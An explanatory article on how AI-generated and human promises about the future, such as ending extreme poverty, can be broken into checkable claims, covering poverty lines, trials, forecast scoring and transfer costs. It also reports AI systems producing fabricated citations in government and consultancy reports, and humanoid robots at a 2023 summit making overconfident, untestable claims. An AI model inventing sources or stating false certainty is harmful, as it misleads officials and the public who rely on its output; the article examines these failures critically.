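# Can AI-generated promises about the future, such as ending poverty, be checked against evidence?

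## What kinds of claim does an AI make about the future?

Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write documents. People now ask them for policy plans, estimates of what a programme would achieve, and ways to solve problems as large as extreme poverty, which the World Bank (2026) defines as living on less than $3.00 per person per day. The answers mix several kinds of statement in the same fluent prose, and a reader needs to separate them before checking them. Some can be looked up quickly. Others can be checked only by running an experiment or waiting several years, and some depend on values that evidence cannot settle.

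An early public example comes from the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, an event about how technology can support the United Nations' development goals, where nine humanoid robots took reporters' questions on 7 July 2023. Asked about government, the robot Sophia said that robots like it had the potential to govern with "a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness" than people, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023). Its reasons were that robots lack the biases and emotions that can cloud human decisions, and that they process large amounts of data quickly.

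It is hard to think of an observation that would have shown this statement false. Even if a town had given a robot control of its budget and gone bankrupt, the statement could still have been true, because it was about potential and a better robot might come along. It also included no date, no measure of effectiveness and no particular human leaders for comparison. The remark about bias was easier to test, since researchers can check an existing system for bias. A human member of the panel challenged it, saying that all of Sophia's data came from people and would carry some of their biases. Sophia replied that humans and AI working together "can create an effective synergy", which dropped the comparison with human leaders and was no easier to test.

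A prediction that AI would provide good leadership can be tested if it includes a measurable result and a deadline. For example, suppose forty towns volunteer, and twenty of them, chosen at random, let a named AI system draft their 2028 budgets. The prediction could be that by the end of 2029, those twenty will have repaired at least 10% more road per dollar than the other twenty. Road repair may be a poor measure of good leadership, but in 2030 people would know whether the prediction had come true.

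Other robots at the event made claims that were vague in different ways. Grace, a medical robot, told reporters that it would "not be replacing any existing jobs". When its creator Ben Goertzel asked whether it was sure, it answered "Yes, I am sure", according to the Deccan Herald. The claim has no end date, so nobody can ever confirm it, but a single hospital that replaced a worker with Grace would refute it. Ameca, another robot, said it was "only a matter of time" before thousands of robots like it were making a difference. Thousands of useful robots would confirm that claim, but because it sets no deadline, no number of years without them could refute it.

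An undated promise that AI will end poverty has the same form as Ameca's. Adding a date is not enough to make it checkable. "AI will transform the lives of the poor by 2035" lacks a measure, and "AI will reduce extreme poverty by 2035" lacks a threshold, so one fewer person in extreme poverty would satisfy it.

### One plan, five kinds of claim

If the finance ministry of a low-income country asked a language model for a plan to end extreme poverty, the first page of the reply could include all of the following sentences.

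| Kind of claim | Sentence in the plan | When someone could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present fact | In 2026, 811 million people worldwide live in extreme poverty. | Today |
| Effect estimate | A grant of $20 a month to every poor household in a district would cut its extreme poverty rate by a quarter within two years. | After a trial of two years or more |
| Forecast | There is a 70% chance that the global extreme poverty rate for 2030 will be above 9%. | From about 2031 |
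| Recommendation | The government should pay cash grants instead of subsidising fertiliser. | In parts |
| Value judgement | Helping the very poorest matters more than lifting the largest number over the line. | Never by observation alone |

The claim about the present can be checked against published statistics and the household surveys behind them. Checking the estimate of the grant's effect requires comparing places that have the grant with similar places that don't. The forecast can be tested directly only once the outcome is known. Until then, the best substitute is the forecaster's record on earlier questions.

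People easily confuse effect estimates with forecasts because both concern the future and contain numbers. "Poverty will fall after the grants begin" is a forecast, and it can come true because of a good harvest even if the grants do nothing. Grants can also help during a drought in which poverty rises anyway.

The recommendation combines estimates of the effects and costs of grants and fertiliser subsidies with a view about which results matter more. Two ministers can accept every number and still disagree if one cares most about hunger this year and the other about harvests in ten years' time. Evidence can therefore undermine a recommendation by showing that one of its numbers is wrong, but numbers alone never establish it. The robot artist Ai-Da also made a recommendation in Geneva, when it agreed with those who want regulation for some forms of AI.

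Value judgements are easiest to miss when they are built into a plan's target. Lifting a person from $2.90 to $3.00 a day takes 10 cents a day, or $36.50 a year before administrative costs. Lifting a person from $1.50 takes $547.50, fifteen times as much. A plan that promises the largest possible fall in the number of poor people will therefore favour those just below the $3.00 line over the worst off. The ministry can calculate what each priority costs, but choosing between them is a value judgement.

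### The poverty line and the count

Even the simplest claim in the plan, the headcount, depends on a definition that changed recently. The $3.00 poverty line is in 2021 international dollars, which are adjusted so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount in each country. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), statisticians set the line by converting the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars and taking the median. That was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which they rounded to $3.00.

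The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives the latest poverty headcount, 811 million people in 2026, or about one in ten. More than half of them live in nine economies. The headcount is a "nowcast", an estimate for a year whose survey data have not yet arrived. The Bank's statisticians produce it by extending the most recent data with projections of economic growth.

Until June 2025, the World Bank's extreme poverty line was $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. When the Bank replaced it, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, and the rate rose from 9.0% to 10.5%, without anyone losing income. The Bank pointed out that new lines don't change the daily lives of poor people, and *Poverty's meteoric rise* (2025), by the campaign group ONE, described the jump as an increase "on paper".

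The World Bank (2025) introduced new poverty lines, household surveys and price data in one release, and their effects partly offset one another. The 2022 count of poor people rose from 448 million to 559 million in Sub-Saharan Africa and fell from 186 million to 142 million in South Asia. The South Asian fall came largely from a new Indian survey that records more of what households consume. Both changes are revisions to the estimate for the same year, so neither shows that poverty itself rose or fell.

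Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separated the effect of new income data from the effect of a higher poverty line. The new data put real incomes at the bottom tenth of the world distribution 16% higher than the old data had. If the line had only kept pace with inflation, it would have risen to $2.38, and about 540 million people would have been below it in 2024. With the $3.00 line, the count was 817 million, and measured poverty rose even though the same release raised measured incomes among the poorest.

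The estimate for 2024 has also kept changing. It was about 839 million people in September 2025 and 847 million in the World Bank's March 2026 update, and the Bank had lowered it to 824 million by September 2026. The poverty line stayed the same throughout. For 2026, the United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million, about 15 million more than the Bank's latest nowcast. The number also depends on how poverty is defined. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reported 1.2 billion people in "acute" poverty on a UN index that covers housing, electricity, schooling and similar needs. That index had new data for only 13 of its 108 countries.

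A language model that gives any of these figures may be reporting a real statistic, but readers need to know which poverty line, price year and data release it comes from. These details matter even more for a promise. In June 2025, a change in the line alone moved the World Bank's goal of bringing extreme poverty to 3% or less by 2030 further away. The line could change again before the deadline, since the next round of international price data is due in 2027. Stating the line and price year in the promise solves this problem. The Bank still publishes estimates in 2017 prices, and its online platform lets users set their own line, so anyone can check a promise from 2024 against the $2.15 line its author used.

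### Effects, counterfactuals and trials

Extreme poverty in India fell from 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23, by the World Bank's current method. An AI-written plan might credit one Indian programme with the fall and propose copying it. That claim could be wrong even if both percentages are exact, because wages, harvests, prices and other programmes were also changing over the same decade. The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate of a policy's effect depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

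A claim about the future can be based on an old trend. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling after 2013 at its 2000–13 pace. The figure shows how sharply progress has slowed, but the assumption that the old pace could have continued is open to question. China went from a billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 to almost none by 2015, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. China could hardly have repeated that fall, so other countries would have had to reduce poverty much faster to maintain the old pace.

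A randomised trial takes its counterfactual from real people instead. Suppose 200 villages start with 70% of their inhabitants in extreme poverty. Researchers choose 100 of them at random to receive the grant and return after two years. They find 45% in extreme poverty in the grant villages and 60% in the others. Comparing the grant villages before and after would suggest that the grant cut extreme poverty by 25 percentage points. But the rate also fell by 10 points in the villages without the grant, so the trial's estimate is 15 points. That is a cut of a quarter from 60%, as the imaginary plan promised. Random selection stops officials from choosing villages that were about to prosper anyway. The two groups can still differ by chance, particularly when there are few villages, so researchers report a margin of error with the estimate.

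Randomised trials can test claims about grants, textbooks or a chatbot for nurses. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Oli Hanney of VoxDev, a platform for research on development economics, argues that they are unsuited to claims about how AI as a whole will affect a country's economy. Nobody can randomly give half the world's economies advanced AI and keep it from the rest. Hanney wants more economists to study such questions with large-scale models and detailed scenarios, even though the answers will be less certain than their profession likes.

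Researchers often convert effects into standard deviation (SD) units to compare studies of programmes that report different outcomes. The standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies around its average. If a grant raises consumption by 30 cents a day and the standard deviation across households is $1.50, the effect is 0.30 ÷ 1.50 = 0.2 SD. A tutoring scheme that adds 5 points to a test with a standard deviation of 25 points also has an effect of 0.2 SD.

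SD units are convenient, but the size of an effect in these units depends on how much households differ. In a district where households are more alike, with a standard deviation of 60 cents, the same 30-cent gain becomes 0.5 SD, even though no family gains any more money. We also can't tell from an effect in SD units how many people it carries past $3.00 a day, because that depends on how many were living just below that line.

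### Scoring a forecast

The plan's forecast gave a 70% chance that the global extreme poverty rate for 2030 will be above 9%. A rate of 8% would not show that the forecaster was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Probabilities can be tested over many forecasts, by checking whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened, and likewise for 20%, 90% and so on. A forecaster whose probabilities match these frequencies is well calibrated. The test needs many forecasts at each probability, because with only 20 at 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see fewer than 12 or more than 16 come true about one time in five.

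Calibration is not enough on its own. If poverty falls in 60% of all countries each year, a forecaster who answers "60%" for every country will be calibrated and will tell a finance minister nothing about the minister's own country. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards forecasters who can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. In its common form it is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

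Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a model makes three forecasts about a country's coming year.

| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The poverty rate falls | 0.8 | Happened (1) | 0.04 |
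| Food prices rise by more than 10% | 0.3 | Did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| Parliament passes the grant law | 0.6 | Did not happen (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.16. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the model did somewhat better than that, though only on three questions. A bolder model that leaned the same way each time but answered 100%, 0% and 100% would score (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Grace's "Yes, I am sure" would score 1, the maximum penalty, if it turned out wrong.

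Squaring the error gives a forecaster who cares about the score a reason to state probabilities honestly. If an event has probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives a worse score of 0.30.

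### Promises that people make about AI

Many of the best-known promises about AI and poverty come from people rather than AI systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, then gives two endings. In the hopeful one, "poverty becomes a thing of the past" by 2029, even in developing countries, thanks to foreign aid and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the other, 2029 also brings "an end to poverty", but humanity is extinct by the mid-2030s. Hanney quotes both passages and calls the predictions insane.

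The poverty predictions in *AI 2027* at least have dates, which Sophia's did not. The web version calls claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and sets out to make predictions that others can judge years later. The poverty predictions only partly meet that standard because they name no threshold, so "a thing of the past" might mean 3% of humanity or nobody. They also depend on AI arriving on the scenario's schedule. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2029 passes with 800 million people in extreme poverty and no superhuman AI, the scenario's timing will have been wrong, but its claim about what such AI does for the poor will remain untested.

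It would not be hard to write a version that can be scored, such as "If AI surpasses people at all tasks by the end of 2027, the World Bank's estimate of the extreme poverty rate for 2029 will be below 3% at the $3.00-a-day line." The Bank's own projection in June 2025 was much higher, at 9% for 2030. By 2026 it was warning that more people would be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless economic growth per person picked up.

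One of the main messages of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is that AI "can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The claim doesn't specify what AI would do or when the decade begins, and nobody will be able to observe how long the same progress would have taken without AI. The Bank adds that gains will come slowly where electricity, schools, institutions or local data are weak. That is useful advice for a government, but it also means that a disappointing decade wouldn't disprove the claim. The Bank makes a far more exact claim in its *Five facts*, where it calculates that if every country matched South Korea's historical pace of poverty reduction, the global poverty rate would fall to 1.2% by 2050. This claim is also conditional, but anyone can check from national statistics whether countries are keeping that pace.

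How a claim can be tested depends on who makes it. A researcher can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, reword it, ask for a probability, and score the model's answers to hundreds of other questions. A published scenario is a single text, and the main evidence about its reliability is its authors' record. *AI 2027* cites a similar scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and says it has aged well. A model trained on *AI 2027* or the World Bank's report may repeat their promises when someone asks about poverty, in which case its answer is not independent evidence for them.

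## How can a promise to end poverty be broken into checkable parts?

Suppose someone asks an AI system how to end extreme poverty and it answers, "A programme of cash transfers costing $120 billion a year will end extreme poverty by 2035." This invented plan has a date and a price, so it is more specific than the robots' remarks in Geneva. But two people could track the programme until 2035 and still disagree about whether it had worked, because the plan includes no threshold for how few poor people would count as an end to poverty and no estimate of what would have happened without the money.

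A checkable version could read as follows:

> If funders pay $120 billion a year in 2021 prices from 2028 to 2035, the World Bank will estimate in September 2037 that no more than 1% of the world's population was living on less than $3.00 a day (in 2021 international dollars) in 2035. Without the transfers, the rate would be about 12%.

The measure here is the share of the population in poverty. A promise about the number of poor people could have a different result, because the number can rise while the share falls. The Korea Times (2026) reported that population growth has caused this in Angola and Zambia, as measured by the UN's wider poverty index.

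The 1% threshold would leave about 80 million people in extreme poverty, and the World Bank's own goal of 3% would leave three times as many. A promise of zero would be almost impossible to keep, because failed harvests and illness will always push some people into poverty. The choice of population also matters, because a country of 20 million people could remain entirely in extreme poverty and add only a quarter of a percentage point to the worldwide rate.

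The promise needs two dates because the count for 2035 will arrive late and then change, as the count for 2024 did. The World Bank (2025) raised the 2024 rate from 10.0% to 10.3%. The Bank raised it again six months later, to 10.4%, when a new survey from Pakistan added 21 million poor people to its region's total. The World Bank's *PIP data update on March 26, 2026* (2026) then corrected the 2026 nowcast for countries that lack survey data, two days after its release. A revision of 0.4 points is small for a rate of 10% but could reverse the verdict on a rate of 0.8%.

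The 12% used for comparison is a rough estimate of the global rate in 2035 without the plan. *Extreme Poverty*, a data story on the World Bank's website (Mahler, 2026), projects that the rate will rise from around 10% today to around 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths. A straight line between those figures gives about 12% in 2035. Stating this estimate in advance stops the plan's supporters from choosing a more flattering comparison afterwards.

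### The claims inside the promise

Nobody can judge the whole promise before 2037, but it depends on smaller claims, some of which people could check this week.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence available | Test | Time until an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount: 811 million people are in extreme poverty. | Present fact | Household surveys and growth projections | Look up the figure and its data release | Minutes, though later surveys may change it |
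| Shortfall: they are $1.00 a day below the line on average. | Present fact | The same surveys | Recalculate it from published poverty statistics | Minutes |
| Targeting: officials can find nearly all poor households. | Forecast | Surveys that record both consumption and living conditions | Try the payment rule on surveyed households that played no part in its design | Weeks, where a recent survey exists |
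| Effect: the transfers raise consumption as planned. | Effect estimate | Trials of smaller programmes | A randomised trial | Two years or more |
| Delivery: the payments reach the right people in full. | Forecast | Records of existing programmes | A pilot, with visits to ask people what they received | Months, and again as the programme grows |
| Financing: funders pay $120 billion every year. | Forecast | Aid and tax records | Compare payments with pledges | Every year to 2035 |
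| Political consent: governments adopt the programme and keep it. | Forecast | Laws, votes and opinion polls | See whether it survives changes of government | Several elections |
| Permanence: people stay above the line after 2035. | Forecast | Surveys that return to the same households | Return to them in later years | 2040 or later |

A reader can check the number of people in poverty only if the source the AI cites exists and contains that figure. The claim about a programme's effect is harder to check, because the results of even a good trial in a few hundred villages may not hold for a national programme.

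### The minimum cost

The headcount and the shortfall are enough to calculate the least that the transfers could cost. Imagine that a government knew exactly how much every person consumed and topped each one up to $3.00 a day, with nothing wasted. The yearly cost would be:

people × average daily shortfall × 365 = 811 million × $1.00 × 365 ≈ $296 billion

This example assumes an average shortfall of $1.00, which anyone can replace with a figure based on the poverty gap index. Our World in Data's *Poverty gap index at $3 a day* (2026) defines the index as the share of people in poverty multiplied by their average shortfall, as a percentage of the poverty line. If the index were 3.3% and the poverty rate 10%, the average shortfall would be 33% of $3.00, or about $1.00. Each extra 10 cents of shortfall adds almost $30 billion a year.

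These are international dollars, which no donor can pay in. Suppose that 20 shillings in some country buy what one US dollar buys in the United States, while a bank there gives 50 shillings for a US dollar. Giving a person one international dollar a day then costs a donor 20 shillings, or 40 US cents. If the ratio were the same everywhere, the $296 billion would become about $118 billion at market exchange rates, and an AI-written plan that used one kind of dollar in place of the other would be wrong by a factor of two and a half. The ratio actually varies, so the calculation must be done country by country, and inflation since 2021 makes the total larger in today's money.

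The number of people to be paid will also change before 2035. Mahler puts population growth at nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than 10% of people are extremely poor. If the number of poor people grew at that pace for nine years, it would pass one billion, and the minimum cost would rise by a quarter.

The plan's $120 billion is therefore almost exactly what perfectly targeted transfers would cost at today's headcount. Our World in Data's *Total shortfall from extreme poverty* warns against treating such a total as the actual cost of ending poverty, because it leaves out the cost of making the transfers and any changes in behaviour they cause. An older Our World in Data article did the same calculation with 2013 figures and the $1.90 line then in use, and arrived at around 160 billion international dollars a year. It also pointed out that the people who need transfers are hard to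 reach.

### The cost of not knowing who is poor

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much that difficulty adds. It is a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), number 34583, and has not been peer reviewed. Household surveys typically cover only 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's people, so governments lack direct data on what almost every household consumes. Asking everyone would be very expensive, and people who knew their answers determined their payments would have a reason to understate their consumption.

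Many governments therefore use a proxy means test. Statisticians use a small survey to learn how consumption relates to things an official can see, such as what a house is made of. Officials then record those things for every household and pay those with low predicted consumption.

Sahoo and colleagues improved on this method using surveys from 23 countries that are home to about half of the world's extremely poor people. They kept characteristics that an official could plausibly verify, including household size, appliances and location. They dropped total income as too hard to verify, and ethnicity, religion and caste as ethically and politically doubtful. In each country, they used 60% of the surveyed households to design a payment rule, then applied it to the other 40% without looking at what those households consumed. To test the targeting without paying anyone, they added each payment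 to the household's recorded consumption and counted who was still below the poverty line.

The main version of the rule minimises the poverty gap that remains after a fixed budget has gone out:

minimise E[max(0, c − Y − t(X))], subject to E[t(X)] ≤ B and t(X) ≥ 0

Here c is the poverty line, Y is a person's consumption, X is the household's visible characteristics, t(X) is the payment to people with those characteristics, B is the budget per person, and E is the average over the population. An extra cent for one type of household narrows the poverty gap only for people of that type who are still poor. The next cent is therefore always best spent on the type with the largest share of people still below the line.

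An invented example shows why this costs so much more than perfect targeting. Ten people live in households that look identical to an official. Five consume $2.00 a day and five consume $4.00. Lifting the poor ones to $3.00 would cost $5 a day if the official could tell who they were. Because the official can't, all ten get $1.00, which costs $10. If only one of the ten were poor, the programme would spend $10 to close a gap of $1. Sahoo and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the cost ranged from 2.4 to 13.6 times the poverty gap and the multiple tended to be higher in countries with less poverty.

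The table gives the paper's results for reducing extreme poverty, measured at the old $2.15 line, from 12% overall to 1% in each of the 23 countries. The rounded figures are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Way of paying | Yearly cost (2023 US dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect knowledge of consumption (same reduction in the poverty gap) | $31 billion |
| Payments of different sizes, based on visible characteristics | $170 billion |
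| One fixed payment per person in each country, with an eligibility rule | $243 billion |
| A standard proxy means test | About $290 billion |
| An equal payment to everyone within a country | About $330 billion |
| The full $2.15 a day to everyone | About $900 billion |

Imperfect information thus makes the best feasible programme 5.5 times as expensive as the ideal one. At the current $3.00 line, the 23-country cost rises from $170 billion to $268 billion. The researchers extended the $2.15 estimate to the whole world using the relationship between a country's poverty rate and its excess cost. They estimated that a global poverty rate of 1% would cost $318 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of the world's economic output, or 0.34% if they fit a curve to the data instead of a straight line. Raising the $318 billion in the same proportion as the 23-country figure gives roughly $500 billion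 for the $3.00 line. This adjustment is crude, but the result is more than four times the invented plan's budget.

The 1% tolerance keeps all these costs down. The last poor people are hard to tell from neighbours who aren't poor, and Sahoo and colleagues conclude that reaching all of them would in effect require paying everybody.

The results also suggest less conflict between lifting the most people over the poverty line and helping the poorest. When transfers were based only on visible characteristics, rules designed to reduce the headcount did so no more cheaply than rules designed to close the gap, which give more to poorer households. To target people just below the line, officials would need more detailed information than the surveys could supply.

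### What the estimate leaves out

In their $170 billion estimate, Sahoo and colleagues assume that giving someone a dollar raises that person's disposable income by a dollar and that other income stays the same. They treat a family that saves its transfer as at least as well off as one that spends it. They also leave out any wider growth that the spending might cause, and this omission could make their estimate too high.

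Other omissions could make the estimate too low. It is for the year of each survey, and families often cross the poverty line, so officials would need fresh surveys to keep the payment rule accurate. The surveys tend to miss refugees and displaced people, and paying all of them $2.15 a day would add up to 0.04% of global output. The researchers also assume that the money is new. If a government paid for the transfers by closing a school meals programme, some families could end up poorer.

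Administration seems cheap by comparison. Registering a household generally costs $1 to $3, and payment companies' percentage fees are about 1% to 3% of the money sent. But those figures come from countries with working registries and banks, such as Brazil, Turkey and Pakistan. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of extremely poor people will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them have conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. Seven, including Sudan and Somalia, have all three. Sahoo and colleagues left out Somalia and Afghanistan because they could not find reliable price conversions. The delivery claim is therefore weakest for the countries where the plan most depends on it.

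Financing is a separate problem. Low-income countries had 23% of the world's extremely poor people in 2013 and 44% in 2023, according to the World Bank, although their share of the world's population barely changed. The programme would cost 11% of national output in the average country that Sahoo and colleagues studied, and they think it implausible that many of these countries could pay for it alone. Growth may not solve this soon enough, because in a United Nations analysis cited in *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024), 24 countries would still have extreme poverty in 2030 even with growth of 7%.

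Foreign aid would need to grow. Rich countries in the OECD gave $223 billion for all purposes in 2023, less than the $318 billion this programme alone would cost, and aid has fallen sharply since. Large inflows would also push up the value of the recipients' currencies, so each donated dollar would buy less. Sahoo and colleagues expect this effect to be big enough to matter, but they don't include it in the cost.

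The estimate is also a yearly cost with no final year. If the payments stopped in 2036, many families could fall back below the line. Paying out $318 billion every year from a 4% return would require a fund of about $8 trillion. Larger payments at the beginning could reduce the total, since some families might earn more than 4% by investing a large grant in a business or a farm, but that is another effect estimate that would need its own trial.

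### How the uncertainty adds up

Suppose that the headcount and the shortfall are right, and leave permanence aside, because the promise can come true in 2035 even if poverty returns later. Five claims remain, on targeting, effect, delivery, financing and consent. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

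An adviser who correctly judges that each step will probably succeed could still be wrong to conclude that the whole plan probably will. The plan's chance of success also depends heavily on the estimates used. It is 59% if each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and 17% if each has a 70% chance. The rewritten promise begins "If funders pay", so it doesn't need the financing claim, and its chance is 41%. However, if the funders don't pay, the promise will remain untested.

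Independence is a poor assumption here. A country with a capable civil service is more likely to find the right households, to pay them on time and to keep voters' support. Imagine a 75% chance that conditions are favourable, in which case each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and a 25% chance that they are unfavourable, in which case each has a 35% chance. Every claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true rises to 58%:

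0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

Dependence between the claims can also make success less likely. A government that pays more households will miss fewer poor ones, but the programme will cost more and funders may refuse. If all we know is that each of the five claims has an 80% chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 0% if the five 20% risks of failure never overlapped, because together they would add up to 100%. To narrow the range, an adviser should estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. For instance, the adviser could estimate how likely the payments are to arrive in full, given that the money is there and officials have found the right households.

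A list of steps can also make a promise look less likely to be kept than it is, because some of the steps may not be necessary. A government that can't identify poor households could pay everyone the same amount. Across the 23 countries, that would cost nearly twice as much as careful targeting, but in some of the poorest, such as Malawi, it would cost only a little more. A step can also partly fail without the whole plan failing, since half the money would still lift many people over the poverty line.

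Poverty could also end for reasons unrelated to the plan. The World Bank estimates that poverty could fall by nearly half if poor workers earned as much as comparable workers who aren't poor, and would fall by a fifth if 75% of working-age adults in poor households were employed. If the plan had a 33% chance of working, and poverty had a 5% chance of ending by 2035 without it, the total chance of poverty ending by then would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 36%.

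The 5% is only an illustration, and it may be generous. According to Báo Mới's *Thế giới có 1/10 số người sống với mức thu nhập*, a Vietnamese news article on the World Bank's 2026 report, cutting extreme poverty to 3% by 2050 would take per-person growth of about 4% a year. That is twice the pace of the past 25 years, even though the target is weaker and the deadline is 15 years later.

### What evidence cannot settle

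Evidence can show who is able to pay. Sahoo and colleagues calculate that $318 billion is 0.49% of the OECD countries' combined output, or 0.38% if China is included, and that the world spends seven times as much on alcoholic drinks. These figures don't establish who should pay. One person may think rich countries owe the money because of their past conduct, another that each government is responsible for its own citizens, and a third that everyone with money to spare should contribute. Sahoo and colleagues also cite a study that found majority support in eleven high-income countries for even higher levels of global redistribution. That result helps forecast political consent, but it doesn't settle who should pay, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes.

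Designing the transfers also involves value judgements. The $170 billion pays for a poverty rate of 1% in each of the 23 countries. A programme could achieve the same average for less money by leaving more people poor where they are most expensive to reach. Leaving ethnicity out of the payment rule may make it less accurate, so a government has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid paying people according to their ethnic group.

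Someone also has to choose the 1% target. The people still below the poverty line would differ from the poor as a whole, because many would be much poorer than their homes and belongings suggest. A family might have a solid house and a refrigerator, for example, but its earner has just died. Economists can estimate the cost of reaching that family too, but they can't calculate whether the money should go to the family or to a clinic.

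## Are the facts and sources behind the advice real?

Suppose the ministry's AI-written plan includes this sentence:

> Rich countries should fund cash transfers to end extreme poverty, because Sahoo and colleagues (2025) found that this would cost only 0.3% of the world's economic output.

An official could first check whether the source cited in the advice exists, since that is the quickest question to answer. The official could then check whether the source supports the claim, whether it is typical of the evidence, and whether the recommendation follows from that evidence.

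The official can find the paper in about a minute by searching for its title, or for working paper number 34583 on the NBER's website. They should open it even if the reference looks plausible, because invented references often attach the names of real researchers and journals to articles that don't exist.

Comparing the claim with the paper takes perhaps an hour. The paper does include the 0.3% figure, but as a yearly cost at the old $2.15 poverty line, and spending that much would still leave 1% of people in extreme poverty. At the $3.00 line, the cost would be closer to 0.5%. The word "found" is also too strong for the result of a simulation.

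Comparing the paper with other evidence takes days or weeks. The official would have to find other estimates, such as the much lower one from Our World in Data, work out why they differ, and decide how much weight to give an unreviewed working paper.

No one can tell by reading alone whether the recommendation follows. Even if the cost were exactly 0.3%, the payments might not reach families in a war zone, and another use of the money might help them more. The sentence also relies on the value judgement that rich countries ought to pay.

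### Official documents with invented sources

Several official documents from 2025 and 2026 failed even the one-minute check. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. At least six of its 67 sources were invented, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, reported by the news site iAfrica. On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft because the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

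The head of Malatsi's department blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and suspended two officials, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026). An independent panel is now rebuilding the policy. In May, the department expected to publish the new version for comment in January 2027, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). By September, Malatsi was promising a draft by March, according to Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). Errors that someone could have found in an afternoon have delayed the policy by at least nine months.

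The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had problems with two reports it published in October and November 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine Der Spiegel. ENISA has since corrected the October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025). Its change log lists revisions in December and January, each described only as "References edited".

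The Trump administration's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. It had 522 footnotes and at least 21 dead links, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026), citing The Washington Post. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

Governments have also paid for reports that cite invented sources. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two cases involving the consulting firm Deloitte. The firm charged Australia $290,000 for a 237-page report on its welfare system that cited nonexistent papers and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of the fee. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid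 nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which used made-up papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte later corrected those citations, but nobody had announced a refund when Paoli wrote in November 2025.

The most serious consequences so far came in a US court. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring every programme to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how healthy bodies function. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the department cited seven articles in support. Two appear to be wholly invented, and three had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

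On 19 August the judge partly granted the request for a preliminary injunction, blocking the new policy until a final ruling (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already cancelled, according to Common Dreams. The citations were one of his reasons. He also thought the rules were probably too vague, contradicted the evidence and changed earlier policy without explanation.

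The evidence that AI caused the errors is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

| Document | Who found the errors, and how | Evidence of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | The news site News24 found articles that the named journals had never published | Admitted by the department; the minister had first called it the most plausible explanation |
| ENISA's reports | Researchers at a German university, the Westfälische Hochschule, clicked on the links | Admitted, but only for "minor editorial revisions" |
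| "Make America Healthy Again" report | The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in the web addresses | Inferred from those traces |
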